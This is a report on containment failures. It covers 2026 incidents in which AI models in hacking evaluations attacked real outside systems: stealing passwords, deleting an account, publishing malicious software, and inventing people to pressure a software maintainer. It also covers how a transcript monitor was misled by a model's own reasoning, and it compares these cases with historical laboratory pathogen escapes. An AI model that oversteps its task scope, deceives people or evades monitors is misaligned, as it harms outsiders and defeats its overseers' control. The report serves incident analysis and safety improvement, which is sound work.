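Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, built the exercises, and neither company tested the isolation before the runs began. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between them but did not explain who misunderstood what. Irregular was still conducting its own investigation at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

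### Seven runs that nobody stopped

| Model | Why it looked beyond the exercise | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, one run | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Took administrator control of a machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Took passwords and got into a database with several hundred records; in one run, deleted a user's account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
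| Mythos 5, one run | It chose a plan that relied on a public software registry | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | It reached its time limit |
| Internal research model, one run | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

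Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened. The damage could easily have been greater, but the registry's security system removed Mythos 5's software within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that check new software for malware.

Several of the models searched elsewhere after their assigned target became unreachable. The early Opus 4.6 recognised that its task was now impossible and tried to abort it, but Anthropic had misconfigured the abort command. The model tried to give up seven more times. OpenAI had also found that its agents lacked a safe way to abandon impossible tasks.

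### The oldest incident was the last to surface

Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, so the evidence went unreviewed for months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents in six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

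The search relied on AI agents and missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August among transcripts it was collecting for METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A filter checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude examined the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

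That result is reassuring, but finding the four incidents again was a fairly easy test because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A filter for internet access may also miss a model that breaks into something without going online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that a separate check of recent internal tests had found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. None led to a compromise outside the sandbox, so they were near misses.

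OpenAI had a similar case with the same partner. On 4 August it disclosed that its models had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular had uncovered the case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that the fault lay in the evaluation supply chain, not in four independent model failures. A shared supplier helps to explain why the same gap kept appearing, but not why one model stopped when it recognised a real company and another carried on.

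### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had told the models they were offline, hacking exercises often contain realistic details, and the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. The internal research model, the newest of the three then under review, had stopped on its own. Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better.

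Anthropic withdrew much of this view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and their recklessness in persisting with the task even when this could cause harm.

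Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Early in its run it wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered that conclusion. When security companies' scanners installed the software, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement of that kind. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

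### Replaying the attacks with different evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test whether a model's stated belief had driven its behaviour. It cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses, so no real systems were at risk. A third model judged the outcomes.

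| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It acknowledged that they might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11, but still acted against them in about 45 per cent, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never continued with its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
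| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task | It stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came last, but in 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the company's system in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged in about 23 per cent, almost always just to read |
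| Internal research model | None; replayed from the point where it had stopped | It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent |
| Internal research model | Permission to abandon a broken task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

Stronger evidence that the systems were real did not make Mythos 5 attack less often, although an unambiguous statement did. This suggests that it did not attack only because it thought the systems were simulated. The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 somewhat better, since that model's behaviour did depend on a mistaken belief. But that belief was about permission, because Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part.

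The replays also undermined Anthropic's most encouraging observation from July, that the internal research model had stopped on its own. That may have been luck. The model might still have stopped later, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was.

The edits and invented responses in these experiments reproduced the original environment imperfectly. Because each replay began partway through a run, the model may have been continuing a pattern already in the transcript. Anthropic's staff could not check all the automated judgements, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal activity and found weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. But such tools can produce plausible descriptions of things that are not there, and Anthropic regarded the results as inconclusive.

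Anthropic found no single cause in its training of Mythos 5, but it now thinks it was a mistake to leave out tasks in which the model practised accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. It thinks the omission probably made the model's behaviour worse. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks and one without, and it chose the second because employees found it much more usable and its scores on safety tests were only slightly worse.

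### The monitor that took the model's word

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor reviews transcripts after the fact, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

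Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. When that reasoning was hidden, the monitor flagged nothing. Reviewing each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would have caught both cases.

A newer monitor, which looks for and blocks attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic built it after the incidents, so its performance on them is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of escape.

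### When internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month that involved no such misunderstanding. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the intended scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

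In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. AISI found no evidence that harm resulted but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

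As AISI stressed, no agent had broken out of its sandbox, but the effects reached people whom AISI had never meant to involve, so the incident was an escape in the broader sense. AISI had restricted its agents' access to its own systems far more tightly than their access to outside systems.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response nine days earlier. The people who understood the alert evidently had the authority to act on it. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself.

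AISI identified several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders. AISI had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

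AISI then studied why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When a transcript grows too long for a model to process at once, a summary replaces its earlier parts. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have received just before the attack, adding up to 16 details which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 in place, the model still attacked in every simulated replay. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

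In Anthropic's experiment, a plain statement that a system was real was enough to stop Mythos 5's original plan. The position of the warning may explain part of the difference between Anthropic's and AISI's results. Anthropic put its statement right before the model's next move, while AISI put its details in a long summary and gave the model up to 50 turns. Anthropic also found that reminders became less effective within a few turns. In both sets of experiments, clear instructions made attacks less likely but did not reliably prevent them.

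Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and each of the other six in 8 per cent or less. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their behaviour, so the researchers could not tell whether those models had become safer or just better at recognising the test. The researchers noted that incidents involving models from Meta and Google fitted the wider pattern.

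### New rules for testing partners

Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In August it admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. After the incidents it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed on 31 August.

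Before outside testing resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It said it was following them itself.

| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run tests offline by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation | Nobody had tested whether the machines were offline |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | Models looked elsewhere when their targets became unreachable |
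| State which targets and actions are allowed, and give limits as instructions | The models heard that they had no internet access, but not that they must not use it |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope | Runs lasted for many hours without anyone noticing |
| Have the model try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close supervision | OpenAI's agents had found flaws in a sandbox that was meant to be sealed |

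Verifying the isolation is the most important of these, since Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. Wording the limits as instructions is an easy improvement that also removes a source of confusion, because a model falsely told that it is offline has a reason to dismiss whatever it finds online as fake. The main weakness is enforcement. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check that partners kept their commitments, and the original failure came from trusting an arrangement that nobody had checked.

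AISI made similar changes. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and has been adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, confirmed that open internet access was no longer AISI's standard practice. On the same day, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

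METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. The initial agreement, which Anthropic had signed by 9 September, was for eight weeks and could be extended. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who could share confidential information. METR could therefore examine why staff had missed the problem, something the terms of the OpenAI investigation had largely prevented. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

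METR appears not to have published findings from either inquiry by early December. It did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses part of Anthropic's August report. But that review was a lighter piece of work, based only on that report and done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication.

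## How the barriers failed and who noticed

People noticed some escapes overnight and others only after a decade. The last column of the table shows the time between the first known crossing of the boundary and somebody understanding that something had got out. Some starting dates are estimates. The last two rows are releases that outsiders took years to explain.

| Case | Barrier people relied on | What crossed it | First signal | Who understood it | Time to recognition |
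|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm, late 1970s | The worm's control of its own size | A corrupted copy | Dozens of crashed computers | The two researchers | Overnight |
| Morris worm, 1988 | A limit on copies per machine | Copies with no maximum | Slow computers | Staff at Stanford, then Berkeley | About 4 hours |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Caps on copying and an expiry date | Copies on office computers worldwide | Errors in engineers' files | An antivirus company in Belarus | Almost a year |
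| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Safety cabinet and inner room | Virus, by a disputed route | A photographer's illness | Hospital staff | About 4 weeks |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | Separation of two viruses | SARS virus in a West Nile sample | A student's fever | Hospital staff | 16 days |
| SARS, Taipei, 2003 | A sealed chamber | Virus from a spill | The researcher's own symptoms | The researcher, who kept quiet, then a hospital | 10 days |
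| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Inactivation, most probably | Live virus in supposedly dead samples | Two staff illnesses in February | Health officials tracing patients | About 11 weeks |
| Foot-and-mouth, Pirbright, 2007 | Disinfection and sealed drains | Virus in waste water, most probably | A sick animal on a farm | Scientists at the Institute for Animal Health | 10 to 15 days |
| Anthrax, Atlanta, 2014 | Chemical treatment and a 24-hour test | Possibly live spores | Growth on a leftover plate | A colleague in the laboratory | About a week |
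| Anthrax, Dugway, to 2015 | Radiation and a test of 5 per cent | Live spores from 17 batches | Dugway's own failed tests | A company that received a shipment | Up to about 10 years |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | No internet access and no contact between agents | Internet traffic, then a break-in | One team's sighting in late May | Security responders, on 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Machines believed to be offline | Attacks on outside organisations | Transcripts that nobody had read | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 7 months for the oldest |
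| AISI's agents, 2026 | The intended scope of the task | Actions against outsiders | Data leaving through an anonymising network | AISI's security team | 3 days |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | An exhaust filter | Airborne spores | A missing filter inside, sick people outside | Staff, then outside scientists | Soon inside, 13 years or more outside |
| Influenza, 1977 | A freezer or a weakened vaccine strain | A virus from about 1950 | An outbreak mainly among the young | Virologists comparing genes | 1 or 2 years to suspect, over 30 for wide acceptance |

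How quickly people noticed a failure depended mostly on how visible the damage was. Administrators noticed within hours when worms crashed or slowed their computers. Infections took days or weeks to recognise, because a person or animal had to fall ill and then be seen by someone who knew what to test for. Stuxnet's spread, Dugway's shipments and the break-ins by Anthropic's models did little obvious harm and continued for months or years. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' actions all along, but these records did not make up for the lack of visible damage.

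Some of these times are probably too short, because investigators tended to date the first escape too late. They started with an escape that had caused trouble and then found a quieter one before it. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Willison (2026) dated the company's earliest incident to April, but Anthropic later found one from January. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* (2026) relayed a timeline in which OpenAI's agents first tried to get out on 9 July, but OpenAI's own report put the first attempt in May. In Beijing, investigators started with a student who fell ill in March and then found two colleagues who had been ill in February.

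### Five faults that recur

Five faults recur: a safe state that nobody checked, a miscalculated limit, a shared channel between separate compartments, unclear responsibility, and a restart after a partial repair. None occurs in every case.

The most common failure is to assume that something is safe without checking. Researchers in Beijing assumed that their virus was dead, and Anthropic assumed that its test machines were offline. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022), which lists 71 accidental and deliberate incidents, describes another case. In 2004, researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with supposedly dead anthrax, and 49 of them quickly died. The researchers had been handling live bacteria, though none of them caught the disease. Around the same time, a company sent thousands of laboratories test kits that contained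 the pandemic influenza strain of 1957 instead of a harmless one.

Barriers can fail even when people test them. Dugway and the CDC both tested their anthrax, and in 1955 a polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California passed the required safety tests. Dhawan and colleagues report that investigators later found live virus in seven of eight lots, and that the incident left 164 people severely paralysed and killed ten. Part of the fault was trusting a test that was too weak to show the material was safe.

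Miscalculated limits mattered in fewer cases. Morris's limiter, Dugway's radiation and Merial's disinfectant each removed a fixed share of what they were meant to stop, but set no maximum on what got through. Stuxnet fits this pattern less well because its developers deliberately relaxed their limits on spread. Their limit on sabotage was a yes-or-no check of the equipment on each computer, so it worked the same way however many copies existed.

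Shared channels bypassed barriers that looked independent. At Pirbright two organisations used one drain, at OpenAI thousands of agents used one package service, and in Singapore two viruses shared a small room. If two barriers each fail once in 100 uses, and fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a shared channel bypasses both once in 200 uses, the overall risk is about 1 in 200, and improving the barriers would barely reduce it.

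Sharing equipment or test set-ups can also spread one mistake to several places. Manheim and Lewis report that a researcher at Texas A&M University was infected with *Brucella* in 2006 while cleaning a supposedly foolproof aerosol chamber, and that staff at two other universities had accidents with the same chamber that year. Similarly, Irregular's faulty test set-ups reached both Anthropic and OpenAI. But sharing played no obvious part at Dugway, where the treatment itself was inadequate.

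Unclear responsibility between organisations explains much of what went wrong at Pirbright, where nobody would pay for the drains, and in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In Birmingham, WHO's inspectors had doubts that never reached the university. Communication also failed within single organisations. Manheim and Lewis attribute the Sverdlovsk release to a miscommunication about a filter that staff had removed for cleaning. At OpenAI, one team saw forbidden internet access in May, but the company's responders did not understand it in July. The weak point is therefore any handover of information between companies, teams or shifts.

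OpenAI's restart in July 2026 is the clearest example of work resuming after a partial repair, since agents were back on the internet within about a day. The CDC's narrow repair of 2006 failed after eight years. Manheim and Lewis also describe two laboratories that had repeated accidents. One at the University of New Mexico had an anthrax accident in 2003 and another accident the next year. At the University of Chicago, a researcher died of plague in 2009, and someone in the same laboratory caught anthrax through the skin in 2011. Repeated accidents may also reflect how much dangerous work a laboratory does.

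Some incomplete repairs worked. Shoch and Hupp restarted their worms without fully explaining the crash, and the worms ran without further trouble. Merial restarted before the two organisations at Pirbright had agreed how to share information, but the repaired drains contained the next release. When a partial repair works, there is no second accident to investigate, so such repairs probably fail less often than the record suggests.

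The Taipei incident fits none of the five, because the officer knew the correct procedure and took a shortcut to catch a flight. AISI's incident fits only loosely. AISI had deliberately opened its tests to the internet, after judging the risk with weaker models in mind.

### What surveys say about causes

Wider surveys mostly attribute infections and escapes to mistakes by laboratory staff. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, reviewed reports of 309 people infected in laboratories. They attributed 69 per cent of the infections to procedural errors, 7 per cent each to needlestick injuries and spills, and 9 per cent to unknown causes. They also listed 16 escapes of pathogens, including the SARS, Pirbright and American anthrax cases. They attributed ten of these to procedural error and one, Pirbright,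 to engineering failure, and stated no cause for the other five.

The figure of 69 per cent depends heavily on one germ. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounts for 154 of the 309 infections, and Blacksell and colleagues attributed 150 of those to procedural errors. Among the other 155 infections, procedural errors explain about 64, or 41 per cent.

"Procedural error" is also a broad category that includes inadequate training, unsuitable equipment, and breaches of procedure that investigators only suspected. Dugway's shipments count as procedural errors, although the protocol itself was inadequate. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covers 712 infections from 2000 to 2024 and describes most causes as unknown or under-reported. The reviews may disagree partly because they treated suspected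 causes differently.

These surveys cannot really test the five faults, because they record how the germ reached the person, such as through a needle or a splash, but seldom record who was responsible for the equipment or whether the laboratory had recently restarted.

### Outsiders, visible damage and misread signals

Usually an outsider noticed the failure first, or the damage made it obvious. A farmer reported the sick cattle near Pirbright, and a customer found Dugway's live spores. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement.

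In a few cases, the organisation detected the failure itself. The CDC's own staff found the live anthrax in Atlanta, though only because a steriliser door had stuck. AISI's security team noticed data leaving its network, and OpenAI's monitors detected the escape of September 2026. In both AI cases, staff had set up detectors that could directly reveal that a barrier had been crossed, so they did not have to wait for a victim to complain.

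In some cases there was no early signal. Nothing about the tube in Singapore showed that it contained a second virus, and the vaccinated staff in Birmingham were unlikely to fall ill if their laboratory leaked. Better detectors or more testing would help in such cases. Anthropic, by contrast, had the evidence in its transcripts, but nobody had checked them.

More often, someone saw the signal and found an ordinary explanation for it. Janet Parker's doctors blamed her rash on an antibiotic, and staff at MIT thought the Morris worm was a local program out of control. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the alert of 27 June to a hacking test, where some hacking was normal. Each explanation was reasonable on its own. But if one alert in 200 comes from a real escape, staff who dismiss every alert will be right 199 times out of 200 and still miss every escape. Adding detectors does not solve this problem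 and may make it worse by producing more false alarms.

AI agents pose a further difficulty because they may be able to interfere with the alarm. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets OpenAI's agents read in July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### The meat story at Sverdlovsk

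Sometimes insiders know about an escape and conceal it. In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Doctors confirmed the disease on 11 April, and officials blamed contaminated meat. According to articles in Soviet journals the next year, people had caught intestinal anthrax by eating meat from infected livestock and skin anthrax by touching sick animals. The authorities put up posters about the danger and burned uninspected meat at road checkpoints.

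The story was believable because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock, and animals south of the city were dying of it. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the story in the United States, with figures for 96 patients. Several scientists in the audience, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

Meselson's team was able to investigate in the city from 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, combined three kinds of evidence:

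1. They mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty were in a narrow zone about 4 kilometres long, which ran south from a military microbiology facility. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes in the zone, starting on Monday 2 April.
2. They plotted the livestock deaths. Anthrax had struck six villages, all along an extension of the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.
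3. They checked wind records from the airport. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April. It rarely did so again that month.

Contaminated meat could not easily explain a line of victims that matched the wind direction on a single day. A single exposure could still have caused new cases for about six weeks, because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an airborne release from the facility on 2 April had caused the outbreak. They estimated that the released spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram in total.

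The study identified where and when the accident happened, but not what mistake caused it. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system and that someone realised soon afterwards. Dhawan and colleagues write that senior officers knew of the accident but that nobody told the city's officials or the defence ministry in Moscow. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the accident, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause.

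### The influenza strain with 27 missing years

In May 1977 doctors in China detected an H1N1 influenza virus, a type that had disappeared from people in 1957. It soon appeared in the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It mainly affected people under about 20, who were born too late to develop immunity to similar viruses. Virologists found that its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950.

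Influenza viruses accumulate mutations at a fairly steady rate, so a virus that had been spreading since 1950 should have changed a great deal by 1977. *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* (Wertheim, 2010) plotted the genetic change in human influenza viruses against the year each was collected. The returning viruses formed a separate line about 27 years behind the others, so the virus had probably been kept frozen from about 1950 until 1977.

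Some scientists suggested that the virus had lain dormant in animals. Dhawan and colleagues recount that a 2006 paper reported a similar virus in meltwater from Siberian lakes, but that critics showed two years later that this virus had also come from a laboratory.

It is now fairly well established that people reintroduced the virus, but how they did it is disputed. The cause may have been a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a weakened virus. Many samples from 1977 grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that vaccine researchers select for. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that participants at a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution over live H1N1 vaccines, because several researchers outside Western Europe planned to develop and test them.

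This evidence is inconclusive. The WHO warning concerned a newly discovered strain, not the one from 1950. Some of the 1977 samples also lacked the temperature trait, and Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the mixture could have escaped from a laboratory while researchers were still selecting for the trait. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* leaves both explanations open. The argument is also political. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) noted in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* that the accident theory had become popular as an argument against gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities.

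The two explanations involve different barriers. If there was a laboratory accident, the virus would have got past physical containment or working practices. If there was a vaccine trial, people would have been given the virus deliberately, and the main barrier would have been the belief that it was too weak to spread. Wertheim estimated that the virus had circulated for about a year before anyone detected it, so it may not have started in the country that first reported it.

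### The escapes that nobody noticed

Every list like this one omits escapes that nobody noticed. The Sverdlovsk release might have been one of them if the wind had blown over empty country and nobody had fallen ill, because Meselson would have had no outbreak to study. Alibekov said that hundreds of thousands of people might have died if the wind had blown towards the city.

Manheim and Lewis found that most known incidents came to light only in retrospect, often because someone else revealed them. They note that another group's search of medical journals had found only three of their 71 incidents. They also describe an anonymous Belgian survey covering 2007 to 2012, in which laboratory workers reported 74 to 95 infections beyond the three already public, or roughly 25 to 30 unpublished for every published one.

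Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Canada does, and Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events there from 2016 to 2022, including 361 with confirmed human exposure to a pathogen or toxin. Blacksell and colleagues found only three published infections in Canada over more than two decades. The two counts measure different things, because most exposures do not make anyone ill. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, report that only 11 of 639 release reports in the United States from 2004 to 2010 involved infections.

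AI developers can search old transcripts for escapes they missed, as Anthropic did, but outsiders may never learn the results. The Next Web points out that the European Union's requirement to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never released.

The missing cases also limit what anyone can conclude about the five faults. If people assume a barrier works and happen to be right, no accident reveals that they never checked, so nobody knows what share of unchecked barriers fail. Quiet escapes are also more likely to go unrecorded than destructive ones, so the usual delay before recognition is probably longer than in the known cases.

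## Which responses made escapes rarer

A count of escapes can mislead unless we divide it by the amount of risky work done. If a laboratory had two escapes in one decade and one in the next, but ran only a quarter as many risky experiments in the second decade, its escapes per experiment doubled even though the count halved.

Better reporting can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose laboratories have 100 accidents a year and report 20 of them. A reform cuts accidents to 50 a year and persuades staff to report 60 per cent of them. The regulator now receives 30 reports a year instead of 20, although accidents have halved.

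A period without escapes is weaker evidence of a low escape rate than it looks. If escapes happen at random, at an average rate of r per unit of exposure, the chance of having none in n units is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n units without an escape, we can rule out only rates above 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A laboratory that has gone 30 years without an escape may still have a rate as high as one every ten years.

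### Smallpox: fewer sites or safer sites?

The risk of smallpox outbreaks from British laboratories certainly fell after 1978. Laboratories caused, or probably caused, outbreaks in 1966, 1973 and 1978, about one every four years, and there have been none in the 48 years since. At the old rate, Britain could have expected about 12 more, and the chance of having none would be roughly six in a million.

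For most of those 48 years, though, no British laboratory had the virus. Since the end of 1983, only two laboratories in the world have officially held it. Britain's record shows that getting rid of a pathogen prevents outbreaks, but it doesn't show how safe a laboratory is if it keeps working with one.

The two remaining laboratories are a better test of that. Together they have had about 86 laboratory-years since 1983 with no known escape, so their true rate could be as high as 3/86, or one escape in 29 laboratory-years. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many British laboratories worked with the virus between 1966 and 1978. The table shows the comparison for three possible averages of that number.

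| British laboratories at work | Laboratory-years, 1966–1978 | Outbreaks | Does the later record suggest safer sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 1 in 12 laboratory-years | Yes |
| 7 | 84 | 1 in 28 | Barely |
| 15 | 180 | 1 in 60 | No |

Even the first row is uncertain. Three outbreaks in 12 years could come from a true average of between 0.6 and 8.8 outbreaks per 12 years, and the link between the 1966 outbreak and the laboratory was never certain. The two remaining laboratories also stopped research with the live virus for more than three years, so some of their 86 laboratory-years carried little risk.

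The case for having fewer sites is independent of these points. WHO's campaign cut the number of laboratories from 75 to two, so if the risk at each site stayed the same, the expected number of escapes fell by 97 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if the remaining sites took on the closed sites' work. A closing date can also raise the risk for a while, as it did when Birmingham's laboratory rushed to finish its research.

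### Fort Detrick: cabinets first, then vaccines

Some of the best before-and-after figures come from Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army researched biological weapons from 1943 to 1969. Staff worked with concentrated germs, sprayed them at animals and grew them in bulk. Arnold Wedum, who joined in 1946 and ran health and safety there until 1972, promoted gas-tight cabinets and vaccination, among other precautions. Wilhelmsen and Hawley write in *Biosafety* that many people regard him as the father of the American biosafety profession.

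Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues (2004) reviewed the programme's illness records in *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents*. Protective measures and training alone had prevented most infections with anthrax, plague and glanders, a bacterial disease of horses, but they were not enough against three other diseases, even with safety cabinets.

| Disease | Average infections a year before a vaccine | After |
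|---|---|---|
| Tularemia, a bacterial disease of rabbits and rodents | 15 | 1 |
| Q fever, a bacterial disease of livestock | 3.4 | 0 |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a viral brain infection | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Together these infections fell by 92 per cent. Infectious dose probably explains the difference between the two groups of diseases. Wilhelmsen and Hawley list about 1,300 organisms as the infectious dose for inhaled anthrax, but only ten for tularemia and one for Q fever. A cabinet that lets a few dozen bacteria through may protect its user well against anthrax but hardly at all against tularemia.

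Fort Detrick's infection counts are more trustworthy than most. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011), the site tested its workers' blood every year, treated every infection as laboratory-acquired until someone proved otherwise, and did not discipline people for reporting accidents. Blood tests matter because routine testing has found laboratory workers who had been infected without anyone knowing of an accident, as Manheim and Lewis point out.

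But cabinets, filters and working methods were also improving over the same decades, and annual averages do not show whether staff handled as much of each germ after the vaccine arrived. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks* (2010) links the later fall in infections at the Army's Fort Detrick institute to a combination of better buildings, practices and technology. A fifteenfold fall in tularemia is still hard to attribute to gradual improvement, especially because cabinets had already failed to stop the disease.

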